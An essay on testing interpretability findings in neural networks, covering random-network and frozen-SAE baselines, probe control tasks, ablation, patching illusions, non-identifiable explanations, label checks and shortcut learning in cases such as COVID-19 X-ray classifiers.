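Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this history counts against robustness, the principle that agreement between different techniques is a sign of reality. Rasmussen also found the microscopists' reasoning circular, because they judged their experiments by whether the results were as expected. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that, on a fuller reading of the research, the more robust body of data ultimately counted against the mesosome, so microscopists were right to rely on robustness.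 Hudson's *Mesosomes* (1999) attributes the outcome to "reliable process reasoning", in which scientists justify a result by showing that the process that produced it is reliable.

Culp's and Hudson's positions seem easier to reconcile than their dispute suggests. Agreement between techniques is strong evidence only if they would go wrong for different reasons, and checking that requires examining how each one works. Suppose each of three instruments has a 5% chance of producing the same false structure through a fault of its own. If the faults are independent, all three will produce it in one case in 8,000. But if the structure comes from a fixative used on all three specimens, and the fixative creates it 5% of the time, all three instruments will show it 5% of the time. Using thirty instruments on specimens treated with that fixative would not lower the rate.

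The HIV dispute ended with the stronger kind of agreement, between different methods. Mao's group had reported a cavity in the middle of the trimer. *HIV Structural Studies Undermine Prior Work* (Grant) describes three papers from October 2013 that reported similar structures, with three helices around a central spike and no cavity. *HIV Envelope Trimer*, from the microscopy centre NRAMM, notes that researchers solved the structure independently by cryo-EM and by X-ray crystallography. Crystallography requires the protein to form crystals, which an error in choosing particles from noisy pictures could not have affected.

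### What carries over to neural networks

A network with random weights is the direct counterpart of the dead salmon, and a 2025 paper on interpretability is named after the fish. Following Eklund's experiment, a researcher could test the method on many such networks to learn how often it finds a pattern in them.

The equivalent of Hacking's grid for a neural network is a pattern planted in its training data. Someone studying the crop network could draw faint stripes on a random tenth of the training images, add one tonne to the recorded yields of those fields and train a new network. If the new network predicts higher yields for striped images, it has learned the pattern, and a method of reading findings out of the network that can't find the stripes is probably missing other things too.

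Keeping two halves of the data apart also works. The researcher can divide the fields before doing anything else, find and describe a feature using one half, and repeat the search from scratch on the other. As with particle pickers, though, the results may agree because of a shared error if the same satellite photographed both halves or the same language model labelled the features in both. Separately trained networks that share training data may agree for the same reason. A linear probe and an SAE that find the same moisture direction may also share an error, because both look for directions in the same activations, much as two microscopes might examine the same slice.

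In some respects a network is easier to study than a cell. Recording its activations leaves it unchanged, unlike treating a cell with fixative. An experimenter can also set one activation to an exact value, undo the change and repeat it on a thousand inputs, which is impossible when probing a cell with a needle.

The analogy with microscopy is limited because a trained network is fitted to records of the thing being studied, in this case fields. For Hacking, an image lets us see a cell if it maps interactions between the cell and the radiation that forms the image. An accurate painting of the cell, made from an earlier picture, does not count, even if both are shown on the same screen. A trained network is closer to the painting. Errors can arise when the network learns from the records or when a researcher reads the network, and microscopists' tests mostly address the reading. Suppose a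 researcher is 95% sure of having read the crop network correctly, and thinks that what it learned about moisture has a 60% chance of holding on real farmland. The chance that both are right is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. A flawless reading method would raise this to 60%, and raising it further would require evidence about the fields and how people recorded them.

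## Checking whether the method finds the same pattern in a random network

A researcher can make as many randomly weighted copies of the crop network as the available computing power allows. Repeating the analysis on them takes far fewer resources than collecting new data, so this check should come early.

### The randomisation test

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, set out the comparison as a standard statistical test:

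1. Choose a number *T* that measures the strength of the finding, such as a feature's correlation with yield or a probe's accuracy on held-out data.
2. Build *B* null models. Each keeps most of the original set-up but destroys whatever the claim is about, for example by randomising the network's weights or shuffling the labels.
3. Run the same analysis on every null model and record *T* each time.
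4. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of null models whose *T* is at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means null models rarely do as well. The added 1s keep the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold.

The analysis of each random network has to include the search for the best feature. If the yield feature was the best of 16,000 SAE features, each random network needs its own SAE and its own best feature out of 16,000. Comparing the best trained feature with a typical random one would repeat the mistake behind the portrait of Einstein, where the software kept only the best matches. Suppose the researcher does this search in 99 random networks, and in five of them the best feature has a correlation of at least 0.7. Then *p* = 6/100 = 0.06, and the finding looks much weaker than it did when the researcher knew only that the correlation was 0.7 across ten thousand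 fields.

The number of random networks tested limits how small *p* can get. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one of them does as well as the trained network, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095. Getting *p* down to 0.001 requires at least 999 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing results, with 20 random networks for each. In the first, linear probes read from BERT, a language model, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own arbitrary list of numbers. The average over a sentence therefore depends on which words are in it, and a probe can learn which numbers go with "awful". The trained network's advantage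 grew in later layers, and with only 20 copies the test could easily miss a modest difference. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but the probes' better-than-chance accuracy was poor evidence that it had.

The second group of probes identified parts of speech, and here BERT's middle layers remained significantly better than the random copies, though by much less than they had beaten a simple baseline. The third group predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each word, and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone already held some geography, but the trained model's final layers clearly beat the random ones. (The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives *R*² as about 0.12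 before the random layers and 0.38 after them, and calls this a decrease.)

### Saliency maps and control tasks

Researchers ran such tests before they began using SAEs on language models. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised a classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. The Guided Backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

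In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. Looking at the maps was a poor way to check whether they depended on what the network had learned. Maps from another method, integrated gradients, still showed the outline of a bird after the experimenters randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to about zero.

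Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of pictures could also make maps of trained and random networks look alike. If an image contains one digit on a black background, a good map of a trained network highlights the digit, and so may a good map of a random network, because there is nothing else to highlight. They made pictures that paired, say, an espresso with a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one of the two groups. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the test on earlier pictures, passed it on these. It highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for two comparison networks, one with random weights and one trained on ordinary photographs but not on the pairs. A map of a single centred object is still uninformative about training, but one failure is not enough to reject a method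 in every setting.

With probes there is a further suspect, because the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that names parts of speech reads them from the activations or memorises them word by word. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "the" might always count as tag 17. A probe can learn such a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

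selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, because it could memorise more of the random tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point, whereas dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't help. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

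Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell what the probe has exploited. It doesn't show that the information is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where the control was misleading. Its probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations can themselves encode which word is present, so success on the control task may not come from the probe itself.

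A better control tests a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, so position alone can't explain the results.

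When the target is a number, errors are easier to compare as a ratio. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probed for geography, shuffled its targets ten times and reported 1 − (probe's error / average error with shuffled targets). If the probe's error were 300 km and the average error with shuffled targets were 1,200 km, the result would be 0.75.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

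Heap and colleagues applied the random-network test to SAEs, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features, then used each description to judge whether highlighted words in a text activated that feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained network and its random versions. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced a word's embedding with new random noise each time the word occurred.

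The describable features found in a random network may come from sparse structure already present in its inputs. Suppose the inputs to a layer are sparse combinations of directions, *x = Dz*, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx = (WD)z*. The directions change, but the same few entries of *z* are active for each input, so an SAE can still find the new directions. A real network also applies nonlinear functions between such multiplications. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, sparse structure survived these too, and random networks sometimes seemed to add to it. They leave open whether the preserved or the added structure explains the language-model results.

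SAE researchers commenting in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* blamed the scoring. Many features of a random network respond to a single word, and "activates on the word 'file'" is about the easiest description for a language model to write or check. One commenter pointed to a feature that tracks position in the text, which they did not expect an SAE to find in a random network.

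Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words. A feature that responds to only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but tended to stay low in random ones. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which examined 3.5 million features from five trained models, likewise found single-word features concentrated in the first layer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), features from a random GPT-2 also got high description scores but did not reappear when the SAE was retrained.

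Other methods pass this check. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features directly in the activations of three language models, without an SAE. Its average detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 in random ones. It used only one random copy of each model, so we can't tell how much random copies vary, but a gap this large is unlikely to appear in all three models by chance.

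The defenders are right that the problem lies in the scores, and Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from training. But a researcher whose only evidence for a feature is a high description score still needs a measure on which trained and random networks differ.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Comparison with a random network tests whether a finding depends on the network's training, but not whether it depends on the SAE's training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined the role of the SAE's training in two ways, first with artificial activations whose true features they knew.

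They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four designs of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. To judge reconstruction, they used

explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

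To judge how well the SAE recovered each true feature, they found the SAE feature with the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

When all true features were equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. It allows exactly the same number of active features for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict rule made it harder for TopK to reach a wrong solution.

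They then made some features far more common than others, as in real language models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Of the 3,200 true features, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7–9%, or roughly 220 to 290. Nearly all of these were the most common ones. This matters for discovering anything new, because an unfamiliar pattern is more likely to be among the rare features that the SAEs missed. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently of each other. However, TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and the other three did poorly.

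Nobody has a list of the true features in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones they had partly prevented from learning. An SAE's encoder sets how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder holds the features' directions. In one baseline, they froze the decoder at random directions and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder and trained the decoder and the activation thresholds. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

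They trained all of these on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and evaluated them in several ways. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, for example, two professions, and measures the accuracy of a probe that uses only this feature. Causal editing swaps features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" to test whether the swap can change the city's country without changing its language.

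The paper's headline is that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But no single baseline achieves all of this. The results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 show the differences:

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
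| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder produced the match on causal editing and the high interpretability score. The fully frozen decoder produced the match on probing but did much worse at editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Across two models, three layers in total and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance.

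The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature. However, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this baseline can learn a great deal. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the causal editing score only to 0.68. That is stronger evidence for their case, but a direction can still reach 0.31 under the tighter limit.

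The remaining results are still awkward for SAE research. Sparse probing scores fell by only 0.03 when the decoder was completely frozen. The SAE had 73,728 features, and with so many, some will match a profession or a news topic by chance, so reporting the best of them shows very little about what the SAE learned. The metrics are also too imprecise to settle small differences. Chanin audited the standard SAE benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of its metrics should not be used at all and that the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. Nearly equal scores on such a metric are therefore weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

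Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design, repeating the runs with several seeds, and examining the gap on each metric separately. This advice also makes sense for a single finding. A moisture feature that scores far higher than its counterparts from frozen SAEs has passed a harder test than one with a high score and no baseline.

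### What a failed test means

A pattern that also appears in a random network may still be true of the world, because a random network passes on much of the structure in its inputs, as the random filters did with forest cover. The researcher just can't cite the trained network's success as a reason to believe it. The next step is to try the analysis on the pictures themselves, using something as simple as average colour, and to leave the network out of the claim if that works equally well.

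Many results will fall between passing and failing. Suppose the best feature correlates with yield at 0.70 in the trained network and at about 0.60 in random ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the trained feature accounts for 49% of the variance in yield and the random ones for about 36%. An accurate report would credit training only with the difference of about 13 percentage points, and the next step would be to investigate what explains that difference.

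Passing this check also doesn't show that a pattern is true of the world, since a shortcut such as the camera feature may well be stronger in the trained network than in random copies.

### Choosing the null model

Each null model destroys one thing and keeps the rest, and a researcher should choose one that destroys exactly what the claim is about.

| Claim | Suitable null model |
|---|---|
| The network learned the feature in training | The same architecture with random weights, drawn many times |
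| A language model's later layers add something to its embeddings | Random later layers on top of the trained embeddings |
| A saliency map reflects what the network learned from the labels | A network trained on shuffled labels |
| A probe reads the property and doesn't memorise it | The same probe on a control task |
| Training the SAE produced the feature | An SAE with frozen parts, on the same trained network |
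| The feature predicts yield within regions | The same fields, with yields shuffled inside each region |

How the weights are randomised also matters. Heap and colleagues found that the trained network was more similar to networks with random weights of the same average and spread than to its own state before training. These matched networks are usually the better comparison, because a difference between them and the trained network can't be due merely to the size of the weights.

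The last row of the table shows that the choice can decide whether a feature passes. The camera feature's correlation of 0.71 with yield comes entirely from the difference between valley and uplands. Shuffling yields across all ten thousand fields reduces the correlation to about zero every time, so the feature passes easily. If yields are shuffled only among fields in the same region, each region's average yield stays the same, so the correlation is exactly 0.71 in every shuffle, *p* is 1, and the feature fails. A feature that tracked moisture within each region would lose part of its correlation under the second shuffle and could pass.

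## Checking that the model uses the pattern and that its label is right

If a moisture feature clearly outperforms its counterparts in random networks, training is at least partly responsible. But the network may not use the feature when predicting yield, and the feature may respond to something other than moisture. A probe addresses only whether the activations contain the information, so the researcher must also establish that the network uses that information and that the label describes it correctly.

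### Information that the network ignores

Suppose the last layer of the crop network has two units, *h₁* for soil moisture and *h₂* for cloud cover, and the predicted yield is *ŷ* = 5 + 2*h₁* + 0·*h₂*. A probe with weights (0, 1) reads cloud cover perfectly, but the prediction doesn't depend on *h₂*.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found useless information of this kind in networks trained to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* didn't affect the right answer, but a probe could detect it from the activations well above chance. Smaller networks solved the task equally well and kept less information about the *c*, so networks may keep such information partly because they have spare capacity.

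The same thing happened with English. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using either ordinary sentence pairs or pairs entirely in the past tense, where tense could not help. In one design, probes for tense scored 82.9% on the network trained on ordinary pairs and 82.8% on the one trained on past-tense pairs, against 50% for guessing. Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the embeddings started random, the score in a similar comparison fell from 82% to 61%.

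### Ablation and backup pathways

To find out whether a network uses a component, a researcher can ablate it, which means removing its normal contribution:

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again, replacing the component's activation with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input picked at random.
3. Record how much the output changes.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, with several replacements for each.

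A value from another input is one the network really produces, whereas zero may be far outside the component's normal range. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied a lot between replacements.

A large change in the output shows that it depends on the component, at least for these inputs. A small change is harder to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give a toy model whose output is *x* plus a backup. *x* equals the input and the backup is zero, but if anything changes *x*, the backup supplies the input instead. If the input is 3 and an experimenter sets *x* to zero, the output is still 3, because the sum goes from 3 + 0 to 0 + 3. Ablation therefore suggests that *x* does nothing, although *x* supplied the whole output in the intact model.

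A language model with 7 billion weights behaved similarly when tested on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating one attention layer, which carries information between words, often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. This is called the hydra effect. Some other late layers normally lower the score of the most likely next word, and they lowered it less after an ablation. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that contributed 10 points would therefore appear to contribute only about 3.

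Researchers can avoid this problem by also measuring the direct effect, which means changing the component while holding all later components at their recorded values. In the toy model, the backup then stays at zero and the output drops from 3 to 0. Ordinary ablation is still needed because the direct effect misses whatever a component does through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

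### Patching a dormant pathway

In the Eiffel Tower example, the experimenter replaced a whole activation. To test one feature, we replace only the part of the activation that lies along the feature's direction *v*, scaled to length 1:

1. Run the crop network on a wet field, *A*, and record the layer's activations, *h_A*.
2. Run it on a dry field, *B*, as far as the same layer, which gives *h_B*.
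3. Replace *h_B* with *h_B* + (*v·h_A* − *v·h_B*)*v*.
4. Let the network finish, and compare the predicted yield with its original prediction for *B*.

Even if the prediction rises towards that for the wet field, the network may not store moisture along *v*. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed why in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units are (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0·*h₁* + 2*h₂* + *h₃*, which equals *x*. The first unit varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third passes the input to the output.

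We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The projections are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the activations (1, 0, 1). The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output without changing the third unit, which carries the signal, because variation in the first unit activates the second.

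They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and breaks off just as John hands someone a drink, the model fills in "Mary". They searched one layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching the best direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the model's scores for the two names. Patching the layer's entire activation, which includes that direction, widened the gap by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights multiply to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%.

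Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this last test would reject even the genuine third unit of the toy network. Removing the ineffective part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remnant gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the patching formula needs a direction of length 1, and the remnant's length is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but the rescaled remnant gives 5. The rescaled remnant of the illusory direction also gives 5. Only one direction can affect the network's single output, so the toy network is too small to show whether the test works.

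Their criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component that closes nearly half the gap matters, because several components contribute to the answer. Comparing a direction's effect with that of its whole layer doesn't establish whether the direction is genuine either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at its location.

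Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because a working patch reveals a real fact about the network. That is reasonable if the aim is to control the network. But a pathway that no real field activates contains no knowledge of fields, so it doesn't help someone who wants to learn about farming. The researcher should therefore check how much the effective part of the direction varies on ordinary inputs. In the toy network, it would be enough to notice that the second unit is zero for every input, while the patch sets it to 2.

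### Several explanations that pass the same test

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests. For example, XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "*A* or *B*, but not both" or as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". The outputs are identical, so we would have to look inside the network to learn which method it uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this exhaustively for a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They listed every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that connects inputs to output, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways that fitted its activations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for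 places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Wider networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These are tiny networks with artificial tasks, and some of the tests are lenient because a circuit passes if it gives the right outputs by itself. Still, a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

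Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements an algorithm. The researcher chooses a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Then they copy a variable's value from one input's run into another's, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two outputs agree. Sutter and colleagues showed that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof covers changes to values that actual runs can produce, and it assumes that:

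- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
- at every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Because every input produces different activations, a flexible enough map can use them to identify the input and rearrange them until the answers agree. In experiments, this worked even where the last assumption failed. Language models with random weights, which can't do the Mary and John task, matched an algorithm for it in 100% of tests. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test more informative, but it requires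 assuming that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow.

This matters much more for the claim "The network estimates evaporation and subtracts it from rainfall" than for "Strengthening this direction raises predicted yield", which can be true even if many other explanations also pass. Anyone who claims that a network uses a particular algorithm should give rival algorithms the same kind of map, test them all on new inputs, and report any that do equally well.

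### Whether the label is right

A feature can affect the output and still have the wrong label. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have been confident in a label that failed on the others.

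The BERT neurons studied showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of sentences. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, but also in 82% of those for random directions, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection also occupies its own region of BERT's activations, so the top sentences come from a different region for each collection.

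A better test is to use the label to predict activations on inputs that played no part in writing it. Someone who hasn't seen the activations should make the predictions, and the inputs should include near misses, which share the most obvious property of the top examples but lack the one in the label. For "wet soil", a near miss is ground that is dark but dry, such as burnt stubble. Suppose the researcher tests 300 new fields, with these results:

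| Type of field | Number | Feature active | "Wet soil" predicts correctly | "Dark ground" predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet and dark | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Dry but dark | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Dry and pale | 100 | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| All | 300 | 175 | 205 | 265 |

With the near misses included, "dark ground" is right 88% of the time and "wet soil" only 68%, whereas both labels would be right for 185 of 200 fields without them.

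Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, ran into this problem with Boltz-1, an open-source model that predicts protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids, whose positions biologists call residues. For each of 141 SAE features, they gave a language model five stretches of protein with certain residues highlighted. Four stretches activated the feature, and the language model had to identify the fifth, an intruder. Seventeen features passed, meaning that the language model's accuracy was at least 50%, compared with 20% for guessing.

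The judge seems to have noticed little beyond which amino acids were highlighted. Over all the trials it was right 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids scored 36.3%. In 150 trials the intruder was a near miss, with the same most common highlighted amino acid as the genuine examples. There the judge scored 15.3%, no better than guessing. (A judge can also fail features that deserve to pass. On 20 features that were known to track single amino acids, this one scored 17% when its answers could be only 16 tokens long, and 97% when they could be 512.)

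Jedryszek and Crook therefore tested the labels separately. A language model had written a description of each feature, usually naming an amino acid and the context in which it activates the feature, such as "cysteine in zinc-coordinating motifs". All 17 claims about amino acids held, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. To test the context, they computed

enrichment = (share of the feature's active residues in that context) / (share of all residues of the same kind in that context)

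Restricting the comparison to residues of the same kind is important. One feature was labeled "proline at structural boundaries", but its enrichment among prolines was only 0.94, because it responded to 86.5% of all prolines wherever they were. "Proline" would have been a better label. Another feature supposedly marked the histidine in a three-residue motif found in enzymes called kinases. Its enrichment was 114 among histidines, but would have been a misleading 4,516 among all residues. Even with an enrichment of 114, the label is not a good predictor, since the feature detected only 9 of the 23 motifs and nearly half of its activations were elsewhere.

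Two of the five failed context claims were tested on only four and seven active residues in the relevant context, so they may still be right. The language model that wrote the labels also had help from notes in a protein database. Excluding the proteins shown to it changed no verdict, but excluding every protein that had supplied an example for a feature left two features untestable and pushed a third below the threshold. Jedryszek and Crook say they haven't tested whether Boltz-1 uses any of these features, which would require an intervention.

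A feature that passes all three checks is a faithful finding, but it may still be false of the world. The camera feature could easily pass. A probe could read it, and if the network relied on nothing else, switching it would change the predicted yield by 3 tonnes per hectare, the difference between the valley and the uplands. The label "first satellite" would predict its activation on new pictures, including near misses. The fields in that satellite's pictures yield more because of where it took the pictures, and no experiment on the activations could show this.

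## Looking for shortcuts and flaws in how the data were collected

To find a flaw like the one behind the camera feature, the researcher has to investigate how people chose, photographed and labelled the fields.

### Why training favours shortcuts

As the camera feature showed, training rewards any correlation that lowers the error, and it doesn't reliably favour the best predictor. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a small network relied more on an easy clue (predictivity 0.8) than on a harder but more predictive one (0.9). *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) found a similar preference in a network that classified pictures by the colours of a circle and a square. When the circle was larger, the network relied on it too heavily, even if the square was the better guide. A camera's tint has a similar advantage over wet soil, because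 the tint covers the whole picture, whereas the soil may show only between the rows of a crop.

More data helps only up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were choosing the model *p* with the lowest total cost:

cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

Here *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the number of extra bits per example that its inaccuracy costs. With invented numbers for the crop network, the cheapest model changes twice as the data grow:

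| What the model uses | *L* | *D* | Cheapest when *N* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera tint | 1,000 | 0.30 | below 20,000 |
| Soil moisture | 5,000 | 0.10 | 20,000 to 900,000 |
| Moisture and the quirks of each region's pictures | 50,000 | 0.05 | above 900,000 |

A small dataset favours the crude shortcut, while a very large one makes it worthwhile to learn complicated signs of where each picture came from. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with misleading colours and watermarks added. When the amount of data changed, the networks' reliance on these cues shifted as the theory predicted.

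### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays almost perfectly. In most of these studies, all the positive images came from one collection and the negative images from others.

In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using one of two pairs of image collections for each network. One pair combined COVID-19 images from an online repository with older images from the US National Institutes of Health, and the other combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain. The AUROC was close to 1 on held-out images from the collections used in training, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from the other pair. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers used saliency maps and a second kind of network that redrew negative images to look positive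 and positive images to look negative. Both methods pointed to areas outside the lungs, including the laterality markers tested in the swapping experiment.

Cropping chest X-rays to the lungs may not stop a network from relying on shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, tried it with a network that had to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The network scored 1.00 on held-out images from the collections used in training but only 0.38 on images from other collections. A score below 0.5 means that, given one patient with each disease, the network usually rated the pneumonia patient as the likelier COVID-19 case. When both kinds of training image came from the same Spanish health system, the scores were 0.96 and 0.63. This second network may have learned something about the disease, but it still lost most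 of its apparent skill on images from other collections.

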